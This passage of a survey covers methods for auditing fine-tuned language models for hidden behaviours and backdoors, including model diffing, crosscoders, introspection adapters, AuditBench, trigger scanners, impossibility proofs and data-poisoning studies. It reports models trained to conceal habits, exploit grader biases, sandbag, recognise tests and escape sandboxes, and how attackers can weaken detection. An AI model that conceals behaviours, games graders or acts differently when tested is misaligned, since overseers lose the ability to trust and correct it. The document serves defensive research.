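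Two adapter files can look completely different and have identical effects. Doubling every number in *B* and halving every number in *A*, for example, leaves their product the same, and *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are infinitely many ways to rewrite an adapter without changing that product. The paper's program first converts each adapter to a standard form. It can then predict some of the adapter's attributes and its performance without running it.

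The deeper problem is that the effect of a weight change depends on the prompt. Someone reading the invented patch can work out what it does for every possible age, but there are too many possible prompts to do the same for a weight change. A change may have no visible effect on the answers to thousands of prompts and still determine the answer to the next one.

Language models have trouble reading weights too. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that a language model given a network's raw weights calculated their statistical properties with few errors. But it guessed the network's purpose by matching those statistics to familiar models and datasets.

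Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, measured how much of an adapter's content people can recover. They studied adapters that developers make to replace "skills", documents that tell a model how to handle a type of task. Using only the weights, their program picked the correct document out of 237 for all 37 test adapters. But when they trained a model to write out the document from the weights, the weights contributed only about one bit of information, whereas picking one of the 11,000 documents used in training would take more than 13 bits.

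The best method that used only an adapter's weights recovered 22% of a document's key instructions. Running the adapter inside its base model and training the combination to write the document recovered 39% to 44%, but only for adapters whose weights contained the document's text. For adapters trained just on answers that followed the document, which is the more common situation, the same method recovered 1% to 2%.

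### Comparing what two models compute

Researchers can find a fine-tune's effects more easily by running it alongside its base model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The simplest form of model diffing is to compare these activations between the two models.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the following procedure:

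1. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both models.
2. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
3. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tune's and averaged the differences at each position.
4. They converted the averages into words by finding which tokens each one made a model more likely to produce.
5. They added an enlarged copy of the average to the fine-tune's activations while it answered everyday requests.

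Averaging the differences across texts removes most of what is particular to each one. If one activation in the fine-tune is 0.5 higher on a text about football, 0.1 lower on a recipe and 0.2 higher on a weather report, the average is a shift of 0.2 that doesn't depend on the topic. In a model fine-tuned on false advice about baking cakes, the average shift corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about how to bake a cake.

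They tested the method on 33 models, each with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, that researchers had fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to conceal a secret word in a guessing game, and six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine. The last had learned to express a love of cats from training on lists of numbers with no mention of cats.

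An AI agent that received the words and the altered answers, and could send five prompts to both models, identified the general purpose of 91% of the fine-tunes. An agent without the activation differences identified 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent recognised the preference for cats without sending any prompts, although a person reading the entire training dataset would have seen only numbers.

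The standard for the 91% was low, though. For a model with false beliefs about baking, for example, naming the topic was enough. Only 30% of the models received one of the top two grades, which required more specific details.

The method also depends on how repetitive the training data is. The researchers taught three small models false facts using 40,000 documents, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. Adding just 4,000 ordinary texts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above a grade of 2 out of 5. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so someone who mixed in ordinary text to hide a change would risk weakening the change.

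Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always making text about cakes slightly more likely. When they removed this constant push, the models became worse at predicting the training documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. The method therefore detects a side effect of monotonous training, and a fine-tune can behave badly without that side effect. When the researchers applied the method to the broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot, they found little or nothing.

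A newer method does better with mixed data and doesn't need activations. Before choosing the next token, a model gives every possible token a score. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the base model's scores with the fine-tune's on about 1,000 ordinary texts and finds the tokens whose scores the fine-tune most often raises. Suppose that after "The weather today is", the base model gives "cake" a score of −4 and the fine-tune gives it −1. Neither model is likely to write "cake", so a person reading their answers would notice nothing, but the increase of 3 may be among the largest for any token.

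In tests, Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. The researchers also tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to have 52 odd habits and then to conceal them. One habit was adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The method produced words related to at least a third of the habits, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

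However, Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the 52 habits to compare with the words. Without that list, someone who saw "chocolate" would have a good idea of what to test, but "population" or "decimal" would be much less helpful. The choice of text also matters. A habit of using colour words in Spanish showed up only with Spanish or multilingual text.

### Separating several changes

Fine-tuning may change a model in several ways, and averaging mixes these changes together. Researchers often separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions in a model's activations and can approximate any activation by adding up a few entries. One entry might be active in text about medicine and another in apologies. People work out what an entry represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

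Researchers can compare two models by training the autoencoder on the differences between their activations, so that its features describe changes. They can also start with a dictionary for the base model and adapt it in stages, changing first the text and then the model, or the reverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, explains that these stages help researchers attribute a feature to the fine-tuning. If the text and the model changed together, a feature might have changed only because the new text was about a different subject.

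A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, but gives each entry two directions, one for each model. The length of a direction indicates how strongly that model uses the entry. Researchers can combine the two lengths into a single number:

*R* = (length in the fine-tune) / (length in the base + length in the fine-tune)

If both lengths are 1, *R* is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If the length is 0.05 in the base and 0.95 in the fine-tune, *R* is 0.95, which suggests the feature belongs almost entirely to the fine-tune.

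Early crosscoders often mislabeled features as unique to the derived model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version. The original type of crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of them weren't.

The fault came from the crosscoder's training, which penalised long directions to keep descriptions simple. If the base model used a feature only weakly, the crosscoder could reduce the penalty by setting the base model's direction for that feature to zero and accepting a small error, which made the feature look new. In other cases, the crosscoder described the base model's version of the feature with a different combination of entries.

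The researchers found these mistakes by checking how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activations. They then trained a crosscoder with a fixed limit on the number of entries it could use, averaging 100 per token, instead of the penalty. Most of the features that appeared specific to the chat version in this crosscoder passed the check, including ones for false information, personal questions and various reasons to refuse a request.

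This repair was not enough for narrow fine-tunes. A crosscoder has a limited number of dictionary entries and uses them mainly for features the models share, because a small change in behaviour contributes little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves 80% of the entries for features the models don't share, and trains those entries to reproduce the difference between the models' activations. It also trains on answers from both models, which makes the differences larger.

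Delta-Crosscoder found relevant features in all ten fine-tunes it was tested on, which were of models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Older crosscoders found them in four to six. The researchers then tested whether the features caused the behaviour. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes, but it agreed when they added the feature from the cake fine-tune to its activations. This is stronger evidence than a list of related words because adding the feature changed the model's answer.

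They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the method would report differences that weren't there. All the values of *R* for the reserved entries were between 0.492 and 0.506, so nothing looked new. That is reassuring, but it comes from only one pair of identical models. A comparison with an ordinary, harmless fine-tune would be a harder test for false alarms.

A user checking a stranger's model may also lack the fine-tuning data, which Kassem and colleagues included in the crosscoder's training by default when they had it. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference, but a user without the data has to assume that result holds for other models. On the model with a preference for cats, Delta-Crosscoder did worse than the simpler activation method, which let an agent ask follow-up questions.

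In 2025, researchers extended crosscoders to models with different designs, whose weights can't be subtracted from each other, by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. In another comparison, they found a mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. The method could help someone choose between two unrelated models. It is less promising for finding a small change in a fine-tune whose base is missing, because unrelated models also differ in many other ways.

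### Training a model to describe the change

Lists of words and features leave a lot of interpretation to the user, so some researchers have trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tunes of a model, each with a favourite topic that it revealed only after a particular three-digit code. They then trained one additional adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes, so that any of them with the adapter attached would correctly name the topic it had been trained on when asked.

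With Qwen3-4B, answers on the 100 held-out fine-tunes averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without the adapter. But an adapter that had learned to report hidden topics scored only 1.25 on models trained on news stories. Another version, trained to report the secret codes, got none of the 100 right on any of the five models tested.

Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a fine-tune's trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. A program can compare a password's hash with a stored one and print "yes" if they match. Anyone reading the program can tell that it sometimes prints "yes", but they may have no practical way to work out the password. A fine-tune may likewise contain enough information to recognise its trigger without containing the trigger in readable form.

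In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the poor transfer between tasks by using larger models and more varied examples. They trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. Then they trained one adapter to make all these versions report what they had learned.

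AuditBench is a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and not to disclose them. An AI agent using the adapter could make ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. With the adapter, the version of Llama with 52 concealed habits disclosed 16 of them, up from two without it. But the model never disclosed that all the habits served one purpose, to get high scores from the programs that grade answers during training.

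In another test, the researchers fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a secret code while refusing the same requests in plain English. The adapter revealed the loss of refusals at least once in seven of the nine, but never revealed the code. A user who learned of the loss of refusals would have good reason to reject the model, but wouldn't know which messages triggered the behaviour and so couldn't easily check whether further training had removed it.

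The adapter also has a high rate of false alarms. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the unmodified Llama, it often reported behaviours that the model didn't have but that appeared in the adapter's training examples. An auditor therefore has to test each reported behaviour before blaming the person who made the fine-tune.

Other systems work from a fine-tune's weights or activations instead of asking it questions. *LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about it, and reports the best results so far on AuditBench. According to the model card for *LoRAcle*, a version for the programming model Qwen3-Coder-30B, it can also read the weight changes from a full fine-tune. This is strong evidence that weight differences can be read in principle. Swadha and colleagues may have recovered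 so little from weights partly because of how they encoded them, as they acknowledge, and partly because they were trying to recover a document's detailed instructions rather than just a description of its main behaviour.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a program that turns a model's activations into a written description. They applied it to the differences in activations between four ordinary models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, and versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The program named the word for most of the fine-tuned versions. The most informative activations came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. The program did worse than the best existing methods on models that had learned to misbehave more generally from training on bad advice.

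An AI agent that only runs both models can also find changes that nobody would guess. Swadha and colleagues trained adapters to play a text-based household game with an arbitrary habit, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. Their agent compared the two models' moves, described the correct habit in 10 of 12 attempts, and never named a wrong one. But it was tested on the tasks where the habits appeared, which a user who doesn't know what to look for might not think to try.

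### How far the comparison can be trusted

Researchers can now identify what many narrow fine-tunes are about, and can sometimes find a feature that controls the new behaviour. They have done this mostly with models of up to 32 billion weights, with a few tests at 70 billion. Cesarano and Monperrus's claim that software tools can't compare trained artifacts is therefore too broad, though it is right about tools that compare files line by line.

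The comparison is still much weaker than a code review because its results are incomplete. A reviewer who reads every line of a patch may misunderstand some of them, but knows the source has no other changes. Someone who runs Diff Mining gets a list of words but cannot tell what is missing from it. On the model with 52 hidden habits, two quite different methods each found roughly a third. A user who investigated and corrected everything on either list could still be left with more than 30.

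Most of the test models are also easier to analyse than the ones people download. Researchers built each to have one unusual behaviour, often by training it on a single subject. The maker of a popular fine-tune may train it on a mix of conversations, programming problems and stories, and this variety weakens the traces that the simplest methods rely on. An attacker could vary the training data deliberately to weaken those traces.

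Model diffing is therefore most useful as a quick way to find reasons for suspicion. If someone publishes a model for writing poetry and the comparison keeps producing words about shares and cryptocurrency, a user should want an explanation. The user learns much less if the comparison produces only words about poetry.

The methods also require different things besides the fine-tune itself:

| Method | What the user needs |
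|---|---|
| Subtracting weights | The base model's weights, in the same design |
| Averaging activation differences | The base model's weights, ordinary text and a computer that can run both models |
| Diff Mining | The scores both models give to possible next tokens, with the same set of tokens in each |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Both models and enough computing power to train a dictionary on about 200 million tokens |
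| Introspection adapter | An adapter that someone has already trained for that base model |

Making an introspection adapter takes a lot of work because it requires creating hundreds of fine-tunes first. Once it exists, people can use it on many fine-tunes of the same base model with little extra work. This would suit a site like Hugging Face, where a few base models have thousands of derivatives.

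All these comparisons depend on choosing the right base. If a user had compared Reflection 70B with Llama 3.1, as its model card suggested, the result would have mixed Shumer's changes with those Meta made between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. An older ancestor can sometimes be good enough. Minder and colleagues compared five false-fact fine-tunes of each of two models with the versions from before chat training, and their agent did about as well as it had with the direct base. But those fine-tunes had unusually strong traces, and a subtler change would be harder to distinguish from the effects of chat training.

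Comparing a derivative with the correct base can still miss a backdoor. If the base already contains one and fine-tuning leaves it alone, both models will respond to the trigger in the same way, so subtracting one from the other will remove the evidence.

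## Testing for behaviour that a comparison does not show

If a base model and its derivative share a backdoor, comparing the two won't reveal it, so testers have to examine the derivative itself. Software auditors have the same problem with flaws that have been in a program for years, because they don't appear in any recent patch.

### How software auditors look for flaws

Programmers write tests for cases they have thought of, such as whether a 15-year-old can create an account. Fuzzing covers some of the cases they missed by sending a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and recording the ones that make it crash. Experts also read the code to look for mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as a login page that accepts an expired password.

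curl, a program for transferring data that runs on more than 30 billion devices, gets all these checks. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, also lists outside audits, memory checks and AI code analysers. AI was a nuisance at first. People sent him reports that chatbots had invented, including one about a function that didn't exist, and in February 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. The reports became much better from about March, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*.

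In May, Anthropic's Mythos model found one vulnerability in curl. By late June the developers had fixed 18 more, one of them 25 years old, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*. On 24 August curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything else. The security company AISLE then ran its own AI system on curl and sent him 29 reports. curl's security team accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026) in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort works for AISLE, which had a reason to publicise this success, but curl's developers decided which reports counted.

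The October release fixed 22 more vulnerabilities. Stenberg says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that one was serious enough for him to bring the release forward by a few weeks. Most of the 22 were probably already in the code when two of the best tools found nothing in August. Auditing had still made curl safer, because the developers fixed what earlier audits found, but it couldn't show that no vulnerabilities were left.

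Two audits can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first audit found two-thirds of the flaws on the second list, so its 20 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 30. The audits found 25 different flaws between them, leaving about five. If both auditors tend to miss the same kinds of flaw, the number left is higher. The estimate also cannot account for a backdoor that someone designed to escape both audits.

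Other projects have had even more reports. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing binaries that had already been fuzzed for years, received 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner and found no false alarms among them (pancake's *Myths in R2Land*, 2026). OpenAI's system also wrote fixes for the Linux kernel issues it found, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Anthropic has used AI to look for logic errors, which fuzzers often miss because the program keeps running. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler among the affected software.

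Much of this success depends on whether people can confirm a suspected flaw. The radare2 reports came with inputs that made the program fail, so the maintainer could test each one. Stenberg finds AI much weaker at judging whether a bug matters for security, and assessing a report can take curl's developers hours or days. A strange answer from an AI model is harder to assess, since people may not agree that it is wrong.

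### The 2025 auditing game

To measure how well people can audit a model, researchers need one whose hidden behaviour they already know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They taught the model that the programs that graded its answers had 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and conceal this. The version of Llama with 52 concealed habits comes from a later replication of this experiment.

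Four teams had three days to identify a model's objective, without knowing how researchers had trained the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of the teams succeeded. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the answers. The successful teams combined conversations with the model, sparse autoencoders and searches of the data.

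This suggests that access matters, but only one team had less access, so its failure could have been bad luck. The training data was unusually helpful because it included documents describing the biases. Someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune rarely gets the training data, and an attacker is unlikely to publish an explanation of the attack. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and prompts and answers were again not enough.

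### Repeating the game with an AI auditor

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. Each of AuditBench's 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

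When the agent could only hold conversations with the models, at least one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had a second model write many different openings, which the model under test continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Another tool, which made the model write the user's side of a conversation, helped with two models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely noticed this in conversation but succeeded in 29 of 32 runs with the tool, because the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic.

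Tools that read or changed the models' activations were less useful. In one case, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. With these models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

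All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to find it, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

### Scanners for hidden triggers

An auditor who tests a model by talking to it is unlikely to find a backdoor that is triggered by a secret phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but not its base model or training data. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data and looks for phrases that might be triggers. It then checks whether any of these phrases affects the model's internal processing in the way triggers usually do. AI News (2026) reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and none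 of 13 clean models.

Suppose one in every 100 fine-tunes has a backdoor of this type. Among 10,000 fine-tunes, the scanner would detect 88 of the 100 backdoored models and miss 12. A model that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of containing such a backdoor, down from 1%, so a clean result is useful. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because even a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 clean models. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the scanner would flag 495 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones.

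The calculation also depends on real backdoors resembling those in the test. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights and acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied answers, such as different pieces of insecure code. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained themselves.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that compares a suspect model with a clean one, possibly from a different family. The researchers train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Because the clean model need not be the suspect's base, the method could expose a backdoor inherited from that base. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever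 a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and the method ranked related prompts near the top of a list of 518 groups. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. An ordinary collection of prompts might contain nothing similar to a trigger that looks like a random password.

If the auditor has the base model, the weights of a small fine-tune can reveal part of a trigger without anyone running the model. Khilar (2026) demonstrates this in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* by subtracting the base model's weights, measuring how strongly the remaining change affects each token in the vocabulary, and looking for tokens with much higher values than in a few clean fine-tunes. For all 14 backdoored models in the main test, the top candidate was part of the trigger, and a related check flagged none of six clean models. In an earlier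 trial with six models, deleting the suspicious token from users' prompts cut the attack's average success rate from 100% to 5%.

But the models in the main test had only about 360 million weights, and Khilar found that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Like model diffing, the method also does not detect a backdoor that is already in the base model.

| Test | What the auditors had | Success | Clean models wrongly flagged |
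|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 auditing game | Prompts and answers | 0 of 1 team | No clean models in the test |
| 2025 auditing game | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | No clean models in the test |
| AuditBench | Conversations | 35.5% of runs | No clean models in the test |
| AuditBench, best tool | The ability to make the model continue any text | 58% of runs | No clean models in the test |
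| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's method | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 |

More access seems to help, but the rows involve different models and tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Success on small models can also be misleading. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a research programme that a US intelligence agency started in 2020. In that programme, methods that analysed weights did best on small models and much worse on large ones. Khilar cites a study in which one such method separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing scores 0.5.

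Searching for the trigger was probably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, though it needed much more computing power. Finding a trigger that works doesn't prove there was an attack, because clean models also learn bad shortcuts. For example, an image model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an auditor who found this shortcut could wrongly blame someone for planting it. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible prompts.

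### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed the tests but emitted far more on the road. An audit that depends on a model's answers has the same weakness if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the model was less likely to break out of restricted environments in controlled tests. It may be safer, but the tests alone can't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model suspecting a test.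 A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, so the 96% figure is a reason to doubt the results, but it doesn't show how often the model was deceptive.

Auditors who have a model's weights can try to stop it from behaving differently when tested. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a particular style only when it detected a test, then altered its activations so that it behaved as it would in normal use. Khilar's method avoids the problem because it never runs the suspect model. Someone testing a derivative through a website can use neither method. Making their prompts look like everyday work is sensible, but it won't reveal a backdoor that needs a secret phrase.

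### What the 2022 proof covers

Better scanners will not remove all doubt. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can find certain backdoors. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details.

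If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the 2022 proof shows that any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can be backdoored so that no efficient test would find even one application on which the clean and backdoored versions disagree. The xz backdoor was similarly protected because it obeyed only commands signed with the attacker's private key, but people could still find it by taking the file apart. If the bank also has the weights and training data, the proof covers two simple kinds of model, neither of which is a language model.

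"Efficient" here means any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proof assumes that no program this fast can solve certain mathematical problems, and the guarantee would no longer hold if someone found a fast way to solve them. The security of online banking depends on a similar assumption about other problems.

According to Khilar's review, other researchers have since extended the results, with one paper covering some image models and another covering a class of deep networks in which even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the backdoor. All these proofs assume an attacker who deliberately constructs the weights. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that an attacker who can only add poisoned training data is much more limited, because an auditor with the weights could reconstruct any backdoor that a model can learn this way. If Kaneko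 is right, some fine-tunes are much easier to audit than others, but a user may not know which kind they have.

The proof therefore rules out an efficient scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. It doesn't show that most backdoors are undetectable, or that anyone has hidden one of this kind in a published model. Scanners can still find backdoors made with ordinary methods, just as malware scanners are useful even though they miss some malware.

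Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead of the finished model. Replaying the training would help only if the customer supplied the random numbers or generated them jointly with the company. In their strongest result, a dishonest company uses the right data and the normal training procedure and interferes only with supposedly random choices, so a replay using the company's own numbers would match perfectly.

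### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without controlling the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size, although the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models, the number of malicious documents also mattered more than their share of the data.

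This makes the documents hard to find by sampling. If Open-1B's 332 million training documents included 250 malicious ones, someone who read 100,000 documents at random would have about a 7% chance of seeing any of them.

The main experiments used a fairly harmless backdoor that made the models write nonsense. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more dangerous behaviour. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch languages. A fine-tuner might therefore weaken an inherited backdoor without knowing it was there, but this is not reliable. In Khilar's experiments, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time after one round of clean fine-tuning.

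### Semgrep and its critic

In July 2026, Semgrep and the blogger flyingpenguin disagreed about what this kind of evidence means for people choosing a model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that people currently can't reliably detect tampering or backdoors in weights, and calls for independent auditors and records of where models come from. Semgrep sells tools that scan code for flaws, and its article reports no tests of its own. In reply, flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that the real problem is lineage and integrity, meaning whether users can establish what a model came from and whether anyone has altered it.

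Semgrep overstates the difference between compiled programs and models when it claims that specialists can work out everything a compiled program does but have "almost no ability" to do this with a model. It is right that nobody can fully describe a large model's behaviour from its weights, but a complete analysis of a large binary is rarely practical either, and model diffing can often identify the purpose of a narrow fine-tune.

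Semgrep's main claim about backdoors is correct if "reliably" means that a clean scan should be enough to rule one out. The best scanners have done well on models that researchers built for testing, but they miss some backdoors, and a well-informed attacker can defeat at least one of them. Semgrep also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

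The critic replies that having the weights makes an audit possible, and cites probes that scored above 99% on Anthropic's own backdoored models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* confirms the figure, which means that, given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe scores the first higher more than 99% of the time. Such a probe could warn a company when somebody uses a backdoor, but a user testing a model before installation would find the backdoor only if they happened to enter the trigger. The result supports the critic's case for open weights but doesn't refute Semgrep's claim about detection.

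flyingpenguin is right that signatures and hashes protect people who want one particular release. If someone publishes a malicious fine-tune of Llama, its hash will differ from that of Meta's model, and users who have recorded the original hash won't install it by accident. But people who choose a derivative want a changed file, and neither a hash nor a signature can show whether the changes are safe.

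Semgrep also cites the 2025 poisoning study as evidence that limited poisoning can produce "persistent behaviors". The critic objects that Semgrep has confused it with Anthropic's earlier work on sleeper agents, which tested whether backdoors survived safety training. The correction is fair because the 2025 study's main finding was about the number of documents, and its backdoors weakened somewhat with more clean training. But it doesn't affect Semgrep's broader point that a huge dataset offers little protection against a small number of malicious documents.

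Semgrep and flyingpenguin both cite Thompson's compiler attack. Semgrep takes it as a warning that users must trust everything that went into a model. Wheeler's answer to the attack was an independent rebuild, and flyingpenguin says the equivalent for a model is to retrain it from data of known origin. Open-1B shows that such retraining can work. It would reveal secret changes made to the weights after the original training, but not malicious documents planted in the published data.
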